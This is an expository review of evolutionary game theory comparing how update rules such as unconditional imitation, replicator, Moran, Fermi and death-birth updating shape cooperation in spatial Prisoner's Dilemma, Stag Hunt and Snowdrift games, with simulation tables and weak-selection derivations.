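Unconditional imitation is the only rule that produces much cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The index is highest, at 0.36, on the triangular lattice with six neighbours, rather than on the eight-neighbour lattice that Nowak and May made famous. In Snowdrift, however, the same rule scores below the well-mixed level on the four-neighbour lattice and on all three random networks.

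Roca and colleagues conclude from these results that the Stag Hunt, not the Prisoner's Dilemma, is the game in which spatial structure reliably supports cooperation. The figures support this for lattices but not for random networks, where the index in the Stag Hunt falls slightly below 0.50 under the Moran rule.

### Fixed partners and shared neighbours

The random networks show how much of each effect comes from merely having a few fixed partners. In the Stag Hunt under the replicator rule, eight fixed partners assigned at random raise the index only from 0.50 to 0.56, while eight arranged on a lattice raise it to 0.83. With four neighbours, the index is 0.62 on the random network and 0.68 on the lattice. As the degree grows, the effect of the random network weakens and that of the lattice gets stronger.

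Roca and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering, which is zero on the lattice with four neighbours and at least 0.4 on the other two lattices. Where a player's neighbours also border each other, a player who has just copied a cooperator is likely to border other cooperators too, which protects the new cooperator.

Fixed partners alone have a larger effect under unconditional imitation. Random networks raise the Stag Hunt index to between 0.84 and 0.91 and the Prisoner's Dilemma index to as much as 0.10. Clustering then roughly triples the Prisoner's Dilemma index with eight neighbours and nearly quadruples it with six.

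This also settles an older disagreement. In 2001, Michael Cohen, Rick Riolo and Robert Axelrod found that random networks supported cooperation as well as lattices did, and concluded that keeping the same partners is what matters. In 2004, Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli concluded that clustering was decisive. Cohen's group had used lattices with four neighbours, which contain no triangles, whereas Ifti's group had used eight. Roca and colleagues added in 2012 that the two groups defined "clustering" differently. Cohen's group meant how many players lie within a given distance, so their finding did not concern triangles.

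Small-world networks provide a further check because they keep nearly all of a lattice's clustering. When Roca and colleagues rewired the eight-neighbour lattice into a small-world network, the Stag Hunt index under the replicator rule fell from 0.832 to 0.825, and the Prisoner's Dilemma index under unconditional imitation fell from 0.204 to 0.197. The shortcuts did speed up the approach to the final state.

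### Mild and harsh Prisoner's Dilemmas

An index averaged over a whole square of games can hide what happens in part of it, so the 2012 article follows single lines through the games, along which a number r measures how severe the dilemma is. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 1 + r and S = −r. There is no dilemma at r = 0, and the gain from defecting and the loss from being exploited are largest at r = 1. On the lattice with eight neighbours, the replicator rule did support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only at low r.

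This agrees with the index of 0.038. Suppose that everyone cooperated wherever the temptation T − 1 and the risk −S added up to less than 0.28, and no one cooperated elsewhere. Cooperators would then win along the line up to r = 0.14, which would look like a noticeable effect on a graph. But the whole region where they won would be a small triangle at the corner of the square, with an area of 0.28²/2, or about 0.04, so the index would also be about 0.04.

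The boundary is known for unconditional imitation with eight neighbours, where a straight front of cooperators advances if T − S is below 5/3. On the line, this condition holds up to r = 1/3. The triangle of games that satisfy it has an area of 0.22, close to the measured index of 0.204. The game with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1, which ended in full defection under both rules, lies outside even this larger triangle because its T − S is 1.8.

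The index also depends on the range of T and S that Roca and colleagues chose for the square. If they had extended T to 3 and S to −2, the same corner of cooperation would have filled a quarter as much of the square. Their statement that the benefit "practically disappears" under other rules is therefore a fair summary of the whole square, but someone interested only in mild dilemmas would reach a different conclusion.

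With four neighbours, even the corner almost disappears. The replicator rule scores 0.005 on the lattice, compared with 0.012 on the random network of the same degree. This is consistent with Moyano and Sánchez's observation that any temptation to defect drives cooperators out on such a lattice.

### Revising all at once or one at a time

Nowak and May's players all revised their strategies at the same time. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) objected that such a simulation can behave differently from the real system it represents, where individuals need not act simultaneously. When they let players in one of Nowak and May's games revise one at a time, cooperation disappeared.

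The order in which players revise their strategies can matter because it affects what they know when they choose. If all revise at once, a defector may copy a successful cooperator just as that cooperator switches to defection, whereas if they revise in turn, the second player reacts to what the first has already done.

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994. They found that cooperators and defectors still coexisted when interactions took place in continuous time, when the players' positions were random in two or three dimensions, and when the best earner won a site only with some probability. In *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia point out that the results of that year's tests were presented as pictures of the lattice, which make it hard to measure how much the change of timing altered the level of cooperation.

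Roca and colleagues measured this by repeating their simulations with players revising one at a time in random order, keeping the total number of revisions the same. The table shows the index on the lattice with eight neighbours.

| Rule | Stag Hunt, together | Stag Hunt, in turn | Snowdrift, together | Snowdrift, in turn | Prisoner's Dilemma, together | Prisoner's Dilemma, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
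| Replicator | 0.832 | 0.835 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Multiple replicator | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.420 | 0.406 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Moran | 0.599 | 0.744 | 0.504 | 0.650 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| Unconditional imitation | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.612 | 0.506 | 0.204 | 0.188 |

Under the replicator rule, timing makes practically no difference to the final state or the path towards it. Under unconditional imitation, the main change is a loss of cooperation in Snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Huberman and Glance's game is in this region, so it is one of the few games for which their objection holds. Roca and colleagues conclude that timing rarely has an effect. That is true of three of the rules in the table, but their own figures show a larger shift for the Moran rule than for unconditional imitation. The index for the Moran rule rises by about 0.15 in both the Stag Hunt and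 Snowdrift.

Grilo and Correia looked for the feature of a rule that causes this sensitivity. In their simulations, 2,500 players played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on networks ranging from lattices to random graphs. At each step, each player revised with probability α, so all players revised together when α = 1 and nearly one at a time when α was very small. To measure sensitivity, they took the standard deviation of cooperation across ten values of α and summed it over eleven values of T. On a small-world network, the sensitivity was 0.014 under the replicator rule and about 0.31 when players always copied their best neighbour.

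They then altered the rules one feature at a time. The replicator rule became sensitive to timing once players could sometimes copy a neighbour that had earned less. A rule in which strategies win in proportion to payoff, in effect the Moran rule at one setting, became much less sensitive once players could no longer copy lower-earning neighbours. The replicator rule also became more sensitive as players grew more likely to pick their best neighbour and to copy it, until the rule turned into copying the best neighbour. Having players take all neighbours into account instead of one doubled the sensitivity score to 0.030. Grilo and Correia trust this last result less, because more of the games then ended in mixtures, and an effect of timing can appear only in mixtures.

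These findings fit the table above. The replicator rule never copies a worse earner and has no strong pull towards the best one, and its index does not change. The Moran rule is sensitive because it can copy worse earners, and unconditional imitation is sensitive because it has a strong pull towards the best one. The directions of the changes also agree with earlier work by Grilo and Correia, which found that revising out of step usually raises cooperation and lowers it only when players almost always copy their best neighbour. In the simulations by Roca and colleagues, revising in turn raised cooperation under the Moran rule, while the only important change under unconditional imitation was the loss of cooperation in part of Snowdrift. Grilo and Correia say they cannot explain why the noise in a rule has this effect.

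Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied the intermediate case in which only part of the population revises at once, and report evidence of a first-order transition, meaning an abrupt jump between two kinds of outcome. Timing can even reverse the effect of the lattice when players have mixed strategies, meaning that each cooperates with its own probability. In Snowdrift games of this type on EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, the lattice makes players less ready to cooperate if everyone revises together and more ready if they revise in turn.

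### Hauert's claim of robustness

Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, made a similar comparison seven years before Roca and colleagues. He used lattices with four and with eight neighbours, varied S and T from −5 to 5, and started with either 20% or 80% cooperators. He tested unconditional imitation, a version of proportional imitation and the Moran rule, each with both kinds of timing. He concluded that space can promote cooperation in a small but important range of Prisoner's Dilemma games, and that his findings were robust.

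Roca and colleagues present their results as a refutation of this robustness, and cite Hauert's remark that his conclusions seemed almost independent of "the update rule of the lattice". Hauert was referring to timing, meaning whether players revise together or in turn. He wrote that the players' own rules had a far stronger influence, that randomness in them shrank the range of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that cooperators could hardly persist in that game under the Moran rule. The two studies therefore largely agree on what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in emphasis. Hauert also noted how narrow the range is. The payoffs that Axelrod made standard (5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited) fall outside it, at T = 2 and S = −0.5 in the notation used here.

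The studies disagree about the Stag Hunt under random rules. Hauert found that the lattice reduces the effect of the starting point, helping cooperators who start at 20% and hurting those who start at 80%. Roca and colleagues found that the lattice increased cooperation from every starting point they tried. When a third, a half and two thirds of the population cooperated at first, the index under the replicator rule was 0.75, 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 in a well-mixed population.

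These figures do not quite rule out Hauert's result. In a well-mixed population that starts with 80% cooperators, the index would be 0.875, so a lattice could raise it only slightly. Roca and colleagues did not test a starting share that high, but the gain they found shrinks from 0.50 to 0.12 as the starting share grows, so at 80% it may be close to zero.

Hauert's short runs are the weaker part of his case. He let the lattice settle for 24 rounds and averaged over the next 24, reasoning that a strategy needs about 25 rounds to spread across a lattice of that size. He warned that some games near the boundary between cooperation and defection take an extremely long time to settle, and that his method tends to overstate how common the rarer strategy is.

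The effect of stopping a simulation early depends on the update rule. Under unconditional imitation, a front of cooperators advances by one site per round, and Roca and colleagues needed to follow typical Stag Hunt games for only 20 rounds. Under the replicator rule, they followed them for 500. A cut-off at 48 rounds is therefore long enough for many games under unconditional imitation but too short under the replicator rule. This is a serious flaw in a comparison of rules, because some of the difference in results will come from how fast the rules act. The cut-off probably also made Hauert underestimate cooperation in Stag Hunt games where clusters were still growing when he stopped.

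### Group games and players with memory

Later work extended the comparison to other kinds of games and players. Hauert (2005), in *Social Dilemmas*, compared the replicator rule with birth-death and death-birth updating on a lattice where players interact in groups, typically of five. Each additional cooperator in a group may add more or less benefit than the one before. Depending on the payoffs, the game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift or the Stag Hunt.

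In the games that resemble Snowdrift, the lattice reduced cooperation most under the replicator rule, much less under birth-death updating, and hardly at all under death-birth updating. In the games that resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, death-birth updating supported many more cooperators than the replicator rule did, and birth-death updating supported fewer.

Even with the rule fixed, the payoffs determine whether a lattice raises or lowers cooperation. Hauert shows three Snowdrift-like games that all settle at 50% cooperators in a well-mixed population. Under the replicator rule on a lattice, cooperators fall to about 40% in one game, stay near 50% in another, and take over all but small patches in the third.

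Death-birth updating has strong effects, while the Moran rule had weak ones in the work of Roca and colleagues, even though both rules fill a site at random with probabilities that depend on payoffs. The Moran rule, however, includes the player itself among the candidates. The main results of Roca and colleagues also come from simultaneous revision, to which the Moran rule is unusually sensitive. When players revised in turn, the Moran rule reached 0.65 in Snowdrift, well above the well-mixed level and the replicator rule's 0.41. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it still did slightly worse than the replicator rule, so timing explains only part of the difference between death-birth and Moran updating.

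The more recent *Role of strategy update rules in the spatial memory-based mixed strategy games* (2021) compares the Moran-like, Fermi and replicator rules in a model where players remember past rounds and choose how likely they are to cooperate instead of simply cooperating or defecting. The Moran-like rule generally produced the fastest growth of cooperative clusters and the most cooperation, and the replicator rule produced the least cooperation. The order was reversed in the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Roca and colleagues simulated with simultaneous revision, where the replicator rule produced more cooperation than the other two. Memory, graded cooperation or the payoff scale could each explain the difference, and a test would have to add them to the simpler model one at a time.

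## Why does the rule decide whether clusters of cooperators grow?

Players on a network can copy only their neighbours, so a cluster of cooperators grows or shrinks at its edge, where cooperators meet defectors. Under every imitative rule, it matters how many cooperating neighbours the players at the edge have. The shape the edge takes as players revise their strategies depends on the rule.

### Local and global density

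Roca and colleagues explain most of their results under random rules by assuming that spatial structure makes the fraction of cooperators among a player's neighbours higher than the fraction in the whole population.

In the Stag Hunt this helps cooperators. With S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the tipping point is 65% cooperators. On an eight-neighbour lattice that starts half cooperative, about one player in seven has six or more cooperating neighbours by chance. With six, a cooperator earns 4.7 and a defector earns 3.9, so cooperation can spread from these neighbourhoods while cooperators elsewhere disappear.

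In Snowdrift the same assumption works against cooperators. With S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the two strategies earn the same when half of a player's neighbours cooperate. If cooperators are clustered, the players who compare payoffs may already face 50% cooperators when only 40% of the population cooperates, and cooperation stops rising at that level. A small cluster raises the payoffs of the defectors around it more than those of its own members, so the members switch to defection. Cooperators lose less in Snowdrift than they gain in the Stag Hunt because Snowdrift clusters break up early, whereas a Stag Hunt cluster can grow until it fills the lattice.

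The Prisoner's Dilemma has neither a tipping point nor a stable mixture. A defector earns more than a cooperator at any given local fraction of cooperators, so raising that fraction equally for both does not change which one earns more.

The assumption cannot hold for every player. If everyone has k neighbours, each cooperator is a neighbour of exactly k players, so the local fractions average out to the global one. Only some players, such as those around a cluster, can face more cooperators than the population average. The argument also compares a cooperator and a defector who face the same local fraction. This fits the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift results under the replicator rule, but it cannot explain why unconditional imitation supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a cooperator in that game can earn more than a neighbouring defector only by having more cooperating neighbours.

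### How triangles let a cluster spread

Clustering protects a new cooperator through the neighbours it shares with the player it copied. On the eight-neighbour lattice, two players side by side share four neighbours, and two who touch diagonally share two. On the four-neighbour lattice, neighbouring players share none, so a new cooperator's only cooperating neighbour may be the one it copied.

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, follow this process step by step on a network of triangles that share corners. Each player belongs to two triangles and so has four neighbours. The game is the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, and players update their strategies using the Fermi rule with little noise.

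Suppose the three members of one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2, and the defectors next to them earn T. One of these defectors will probably soon copy its cooperating neighbour. The new cooperator earns only 1 and may soon switch back. But while it cooperates, the original cooperator beside it earns 3, and the remaining defector in their triangle earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, that defector is likely to copy the original cooperator. If it does, the second triangle is full of cooperators who support each other, and the process can repeat in the next triangle.

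A cluster of cooperators stops growing where two of its branches approach the same defector, who can then exploit both. This is common on a lattice, where paths often loop back, and rarer on a random network. Consistent with this, Vukov and colleagues found that, at low noise, a network of randomly connected triangles supported more cooperation than any other four-neighbour network they compared.

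### A flat border under different rules

Suppose cooperators fill one half of an eight-neighbour lattice and defectors the other half, with a straight border between them, and S = 0 and T = 1.5. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind it, and earns 5. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.5. Behind the border, cooperators earn 8 and defectors earn 0.

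Under unconditional imitation, every border defector copies a cooperator that earned 5, so the whole row converts at once. The new border is also straight, and the next row converts one round later. In other games, a border cooperator earns 5 + 3S and a border defector earns 3T, so the border advances if

5 + 3S > 3T, or T − S < 5/3.

If T − S is above 5/3, the border freezes. Border cooperators keep cooperating because the cooperators behind them earn 8, which border defectors exceed only if T is above 8/3. On the triangular lattice, comparing 4 + 2S with 2T in the same way gives a wider condition for clusters to grow, T − S < 2. This fits the high level of cooperation that unconditional imitation produced on that lattice.

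At an inward corner of the border, by contrast, a defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 7.5 at T = 1.5. Its best-earning cooperating neighbour has only seven cooperators around it and earns 7, so the defector keeps its strategy. With S = 0, defectors hold such corners whenever T is above 7/5, the value at which the level of cooperation jumped in the simulations described earlier. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, reports that when T is between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors spread from irregular parts of the border while cooperators advance along the straight parts, and the balance between the two sets the level of cooperation.

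A three-by-three block of cooperators grows under the same condition as a straight border, and Roca and colleagues found that a two-by-three block is enough. One such block can take over the lattice, so under unconditional imitation the dividing line between full cooperation and full defection in the Stag Hunt stays in the same place whether a third, a half or two thirds of the players cooperate at first. Under the replicator rule, the line moves with the starting share of cooperators.

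With S = 0 and T = 1.5, the same border moves much more slowly under the replicator rule. The constant Φ is 8 × 1.5 = 12. A border defector picks one of its three cooperating neighbours with probability 3/8 and copies it with probability 0.5/12 = 1/24, so it converts with probability 1/64 per round. On a border 100 players long, one or two defectors convert on average in the first round, instead of all of them.

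A lone new cooperator has three cooperators behind it and earns 3. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours each and earn 6. The new cooperator picks one of these two defectors with probability 2/8 and copies it with probability 3/12, so it reverts to defection with probability 1/16 per round, four times the probability that it appeared. The two defectors cannot become cooperators, because none of their neighbours earns more than 6.

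The new cooperator also affects players two places away on either side. There, a border cooperator that earns 5 now touches a defector that earns 6, so the cooperator has a 1/96 chance of becoming a defector. In the row in front, the defectors two places away now have a 1/38 chance of becoming cooperators, up from 1/64, because one of the cooperators they border now earns 6. The border therefore roughens, moving forward in some places and back in others. The calculation does not prove that cooperators die out, because that depends on what happens once the border is ragged and players face many different surroundings.

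The table gives the chances on the original straight border under several rules.

| Rule | Border defector turns cooperator | Border cooperator turns defector |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | 1 | 0 |
| Replicator | 0.016 | 0 |
| Multiple replicator | 0.12 | 0 |
| Moran | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Fermi, β = 10 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Fermi, β = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Under every rule, defectors on a straight border are more likely to switch strategy than cooperators, so the border tends to move in the cooperators' favor in the first step. Only unconditional imitation leaves the border straight after that step.

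### Noise and the extinction of cooperators

Physicists usually describe the randomness of copying under the Fermi rule by the noise level K, which is 1/β, so strong selection means low noise.

Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998) used this rule for a weak Prisoner's Dilemma in which players revised one at a time and, as in Nowak and May's model, also played against themselves. With four neighbours and K = 0.1, cooperators survived up to T = 1.85. With K = 0.5, they survived only up to T = 1.66 but took over completely below T = 1.27.

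The takeover shows that randomness can also help cooperators. In Nowak and May's model, small groups of defectors can persist forever in fixed places at low T. Under the Fermi rule, these groups move around, merge when they meet and sometimes vanish, until none is left. But this benefit depends on self-play. Without it, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, cooperators on the same lattice take over completely only when T is below 0.95 (at K = 0.4), and games with T that low are not Prisoner's Dilemmas.

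Szabó and Tőke found that under the Fermi rule, with eight neighbours and self-play, the value of T at which cooperators died out was below 1.4 at each of three noise levels (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). Under unconditional imitation in the same game, cooperators advance along straight borders up to T = 2. Szabó and Tőke attribute the difference to the loss of straight borders, since cooperators gain along straight borders and defectors gain along irregular ones. Because self-play favours cooperators, their result implies that cooperators would also die out in the border example at T = 1.5 under the Fermi rule at these noise levels. This is good evidence that irregular borders can cause cooperators to die out in that game, but it does not show whether the same happens under the replicator rule, which never lets a player copy someone who earned less.

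Just below the threshold, cooperators survive in scattered colonies that drift, split, merge and disappear, like outbreaks of a disease. Close to the threshold T_c, the fraction of cooperators is proportional to (T_c − T)^0.58, so it falls by about a third each time the distance to the threshold halves. Physicists find the same exponent in many two-dimensional models of spreading and dying out, a family called directed percolation. The exponent does not depend on most details of the model, so the noise level and the payoffs change where cooperators die out but not how their numbers fall as the threshold approaches. Fluctuations become large and slow near the threshold, so simulations need large lattices and long runs to locate it.

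### The best level of noise

In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki mapped the threshold over a wide range of noise levels. Their players followed the Fermi rule, had four neighbours each and did not play against themselves. On the square lattice, the threshold peaked at only about T = 1.1, when K was about 0.32 (β about 3), and fell towards T = 1 at both very low and very high noise.

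*Evolutionary games on graphs* shows the same effect at a fixed temptation of T = 1.03, where cooperators survived only if K was between 0.084 and 1.15. A researcher who tested only K = 0.05 and K = 2 would wrongly conclude that this lattice cannot support cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma.

The result was different on the Kagome lattice, which consists of triangles that share corners. Without noise, the threshold there was 1.5, the same value as in the step-by-step account of spreading triangles. Any noise lowered the threshold.

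Szabó and colleagues also tested a lattice made of groups of four, in which each player is linked to the other members of the group and to one player outside it. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2, higher than the Kagome lattice's 1/3, yet its results were almost the same as those of the square lattice, which has no triangles. A high clustering coefficient is therefore not by itself a reason to expect cooperation. Cooperation survives at vanishing noise when overlapping triangles form a connected path through the whole network, as they do on the Kagome and eight-neighbour lattices. In the lattice made of groups of four, triangles in different groups do not overlap. Roca and colleagues likewise note that the players who provide the clustering must be connected throughout the network.

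In simulations by Vukov and colleagues, random regular networks with four neighbours per node, which have almost no triangles, behaved like the square lattice, and cooperation did best at a noise level K of about 0.37. Cooperators on these networks benefit when a defector occasionally makes the mistake of copying a cooperator that earned less, because this enlarges their cluster. Above a K of about 0.4, these networks supported cooperation better than the random network of triangles did, so the ranking of networks depends on the noise level.

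The effect of noise also depends on whether players interact in pairs or in groups. In public goods games, group members contribute to a common pool, so they affect each other's payoffs even if the network doesn't link them directly. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009) reports that when groups are large, cooperation does best without noise, even on lattices with few or no triangles. On the triangular lattice, this was also true when players interacted in pairs.

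These studies all concern noise in copying, but players may also change strategy at random, whatever their neighbours earn. *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (2009) reports that very little cooperation then remains in the Prisoner's Dilemma if players otherwise only imitate, because defection spreads to the edges of each cluster. In that model, cooperation recovered when players could also move to places where they would earn more.

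### Strong and weak selection

Roca and colleagues compared selection strengths of β = 10, 1 and 0.1 in all four kinds of game on the eight-neighbour lattice. At β = 10, the results resemble those under the replicator rule. As β fell, the lattice had smaller effects on cooperation in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, and the effects in the two games became closer in size. At weak selection, the lattice raises or lowers cooperation by the same amount in Stag Hunt and Snowdrift games that mirror each other across the line S + T = 1.

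The border example shows why the effects shrink. At β = 0.1, a border defector that looks at a cooperator copies it with probability 0.51, and a border cooperator that looks at a defector copies it with probability 0.49, so payoffs hardly influence who copies whom. A player with a high payoff passes on its strategy only slightly more often than its neighbours do. By the time this small advantage has had an effect, random copying has scattered the strategies, so clusters have little influence on their own growth.

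Even without noise, the Fermi rule differs from unconditional imitation because a player still looks at only one random neighbour. On the four-neighbour lattice, the noise-free Fermi rule leaves no cooperators at any T above 1, while unconditional imitation supports many. This suggests that unconditional imitation supports cooperators because players always find the best earner among all their neighbours and act on that with certainty.

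### Imperfect imitation

In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, Roca and colleagues tested whether a rule still works when players make mistakes, since one that doesn't would have little relevance outside simulations. They mixed two rules, so that each time a player revises its strategy, it follows the replicator rule with probability ρ and unconditional imitation otherwise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1 on the eight-neighbour lattice, either rule alone led to full defection. When the rules were mixed, almost everyone ended up cooperating over a wide range of intermediate values of ρ. The level of cooperation was the same with 10,000 and 40,000 players.

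The result comes from the way in which the replicator rule disturbs a frozen border. In this game, a border cooperator earns 2.9 and a border defector 3.3, so a straight border does not move under unconditional imitation. The disturbance starts a short chain of events:

1. A border cooperator that happens to use the replicator rule picks one of the three defectors opposite it and copies it with probability 0.4/14.4, or 1/36. Its chance of defecting in a round is ρ/96.
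2. Its defection leaves some of the defectors opposite with only two cooperating neighbours and a payoff of 2.2. One of them may use the replicator rule to copy a border cooperator that still earns 2.9.
3. The border now has a kink. Beside it, a border cooperator has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6 + 2S = 4.6, while the defector opposite has four and earns 4T = 4.4.
4. That defector copies the cooperator as soon as it uses unconditional imitation. The kink moves along, and the next defector faces the same comparison, until the row has converted.

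The replicator rule creates the kink, and unconditional imitation spreads it quickly. The chain of events needs two uses of the replicator rule, so it starts at a rate proportional to ρ², and the population takes an extremely long time to settle when ρ is close to zero.

For small ρ, the condition for the border to advance changes from T − S < 5/3 to

6 + 2S > 4T, or 2T − S < 3.

At T = 1.1, cooperators can then win with S as low as −0.8, instead of −0.57. They gain most where the risk of being exploited is high and the temptation is low. The two boundaries cross at T = 4/3 and S = −1/3, and above T = 4/3 the irregularities can also set off an invasion by defectors. In the border example with S = 0 and T = 1.5, both payoffs beside a kink are 6, so the mixed rule gives cooperators no advantage there, although pure unconditional imitation does.

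Replacing the replicator rule in the mixture with the Moran rule or the multiple replicator rule gave similar results. Even copying a random neighbour worked if players did it rarely. The second rule needs to disturb cluster borders and act more slowly than unconditional imitation.

Roca and colleagues conclude that the cooperation found under unconditional imitation is a robust outcome and not a singularity. Their simulations support this for players who imitate the best earner but sometimes use another rule. Without such imitation, at ρ = 1, cooperation collapsed. The form of the imperfection also matters. In the 1994 simulations by Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May, where the best earner won a site only with some probability, cooperation fell steadily as the rule moved away from unconditional imitation. Cooperation under unconditional imitation is therefore less fragile than critics suggested,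 but it still requires that rule in the harsher Prisoner's Dilemmas on a lattice.

### How many neighbours a player consults

In the standard random rules, a player compares itself with one neighbour before deciding. Zhang's 2015 University of Groningen thesis, *Coexistence of competing strategies in evolutionary games*, examines what happens when this assumption changes. In the part published that year in *Physical Review E* with three co-authors, players do not need to know anyone's exact payoff. Payoffs affect only a player's probability of switching to the competing strategy.

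When more than one neighbour influenced an update, cooperators and defectors could coexist even in games where one strategy dominates the other, and the level of each could be calculated. Small departures from the usual way of updating made cooperation more likely to persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more likely to die out in Snowdrift.

Consulting several neighbours can let cooperators and defectors coexist when consulting one would not. Suppose that, in a large population where neighbours are random draws, a cooperator who meets a defector switches with probability 0.6, and a defector who meets a cooperator switches with probability 0.5. If players consult one neighbour, more of them always switch to defection than to cooperation, and cooperators disappear.

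Now suppose that players consult two neighbours and switch if either persuades them. When cooperators are rare, a cooperator almost always meets two defectors. Both may persuade it, but it can switch only once, so the second defector has no additional effect. This overlap rarely weakens the influence of cooperators, because a defector rarely meets two of them. Switches in the two directions balance when about 26% of the population cooperates, and the population returns to that level after a disturbance.

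This mechanism needs high switching probabilities. Under the multiple replicator rule, players also consult every neighbour, but they rarely switch. In the border example, each of the three better-earning neighbours persuades a defector with probability 1/24, so two of them rarely do so in the same round and little of their influence is redundant. This may be why the multiple replicator rule gave almost the same results as the replicator rule in the simulations by Roca and colleagues.

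Zhang's results show that cooperators can persist in a Prisoner's Dilemma under random rules too, which weakens the case that unconditional imitation is the only exception among update rules. But the number of neighbours consulted does not fully explain why unconditional imitation succeeds on lattices. Players also consult all their neighbours under the Moran rule, yet it left almost no cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma on the eight-neighbour lattice when everyone revised their strategies at the same time. The Moran rule's random choices break up the straight borders along which cooperators advance under unconditional imitation.

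## What can be proved about update rules?

A proof can cover a whole family of games, networks and payoff scales, not just the ones someone chose to simulate, but it needs simplifying assumptions. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, note that no efficient general method can find the winning strategy on a given network unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Theorists have therefore concentrated on weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly bias copying that is otherwise random.

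### Weak selection and fixation probability

A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over the whole population after one randomly placed player introduces it. If payoffs had no influence, players would copy one another at random until everyone held the same strategy, and the fixation probability in a population of N players would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if small payoffs raise the fixation probability of a single cooperator among defectors above 1/N.

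Ohtsuki and Nowak treat strong selection as the special case, because an individual's fitness usually depends on many things besides the game under study. Assuming weak selection also simplifies the mathematics, because random copying has a known solution and small payoffs shift it in proportion to their size.

If every run lasts until the population is uniform, the stationary cooperation level averaged over runs estimates the fixation probability of cooperators, because each run contributes 1 if cooperators took over and 0 if they died out. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) uses this equivalence to connect theory with simulation. The equivalence also requires the same starting state, but theorists usually start with one cooperator and simulators with cooperators as half the population. Without selection, a single cooperator among 100 players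 takes over in 1% of runs on average, while 50 cooperators on a regular network take over in half of them.

### Clusters form fast, strategies spread slowly

Ohtsuki and Nowak derived their replicator equation on graphs by tracking the fraction of cooperators, x, and how often neighbours share a strategy in a large network of degree k.

Let r be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, minus the chance that a defector's neighbour does. Under random copying, r settles at a value that depends only on the degree. A player that has just copied a neighbour is certain to match it. The player's other k − 1 neighbours are two links away from the neighbour it copied. If one player's strategy is related to another's only through the player between them, the difference over two links is r². Averaging over the k links gives

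r = [1 + (k − 1)r²]/k.

One solution is r = 1, where neighbours always use the same strategy, and the other is r = 1/(k − 1), which is 1/3 with four neighbours. In that second case, if 10% of the population cooperates, 40% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with about 7% of a defector's.

The assumption about two links is the pair approximation. It is exact on an infinite tree, where only one path connects any two players. It also works well on large random regular networks, where short loops are rare, but is less accurate on lattices, which have many.

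Under weak selection, random copying quickly brings r to its settled value, whatever the payoffs, while x changes slowly, at a rate proportional to the intensity of selection, w. So x determines how the strategies are arranged at every moment. McAvoy and Hauert point out that this arrangement is the same for birth-death and death-birth updating, because it comes from copying without selection. Any difference between the rules must therefore come from how they use payoffs.

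### A replicator equation with altered payoffs

The slow change in x follows a replicator equation with altered payoffs. Let R be the payoff of mutual cooperation and P that of mutual defection. The network adds an amount m to a cooperator's payoff against a defector and subtracts the same amount from the defector's payoff against the cooperator. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, prints the corrections in full, and for two strategies they all take the form

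m = [R − P − a(T − S)]/(k − 2).

Cooperators gain from R − P, because players with the same strategy tend to be neighbours. They lose from T − S, the amount by which a defector beats a cooperator when the two meet, and a is the weight on this loss. Only a depends on the update rule. It is 1 for birth-death updating and the Fermi rule, 3/(k + 3) for the Moran rule, and 1/(k + 1) for death-birth updating.

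In the donation game, R = b − c, P = 0, S = −c and T = b. The network changes the gap between a cooperator's and a defector's payoff from −c to m − c in every mixture, so cooperators take over if m is above c and disappear if it is below. With the formula for m, the condition becomes

b/c > (k − 1 + a)/(1 − a).

For death-birth updating this simplifies to b/c > k, and for the Moran rule to b/c > k + 2. For birth-death updating and the Fermi rule, a = 1, which makes the right-hand side infinite, so no benefit is large enough to satisfy the condition. The table shows the calculation for four neighbours, with b = 5 and c = 1.

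| Rule | Correction m | Cooperator against defector | Defector against cooperator | Gap m − c | Winner | Cooperation wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0 | −1 | 5 | −1 | defection | never |
| Birth-death, Fermi | −1 | −2 | 6 | −2 | defection | never |
| Moran | 0.71 | −0.29 | 4.29 | −0.29 | defection | b/c > k + 2 = 6 |
| Death-birth | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | cooperation | b/c > k = 4 |

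The gaps give the direction of change but not its relative speed, because Ohtsuki and Nowak drop a different constant factor from each equation.
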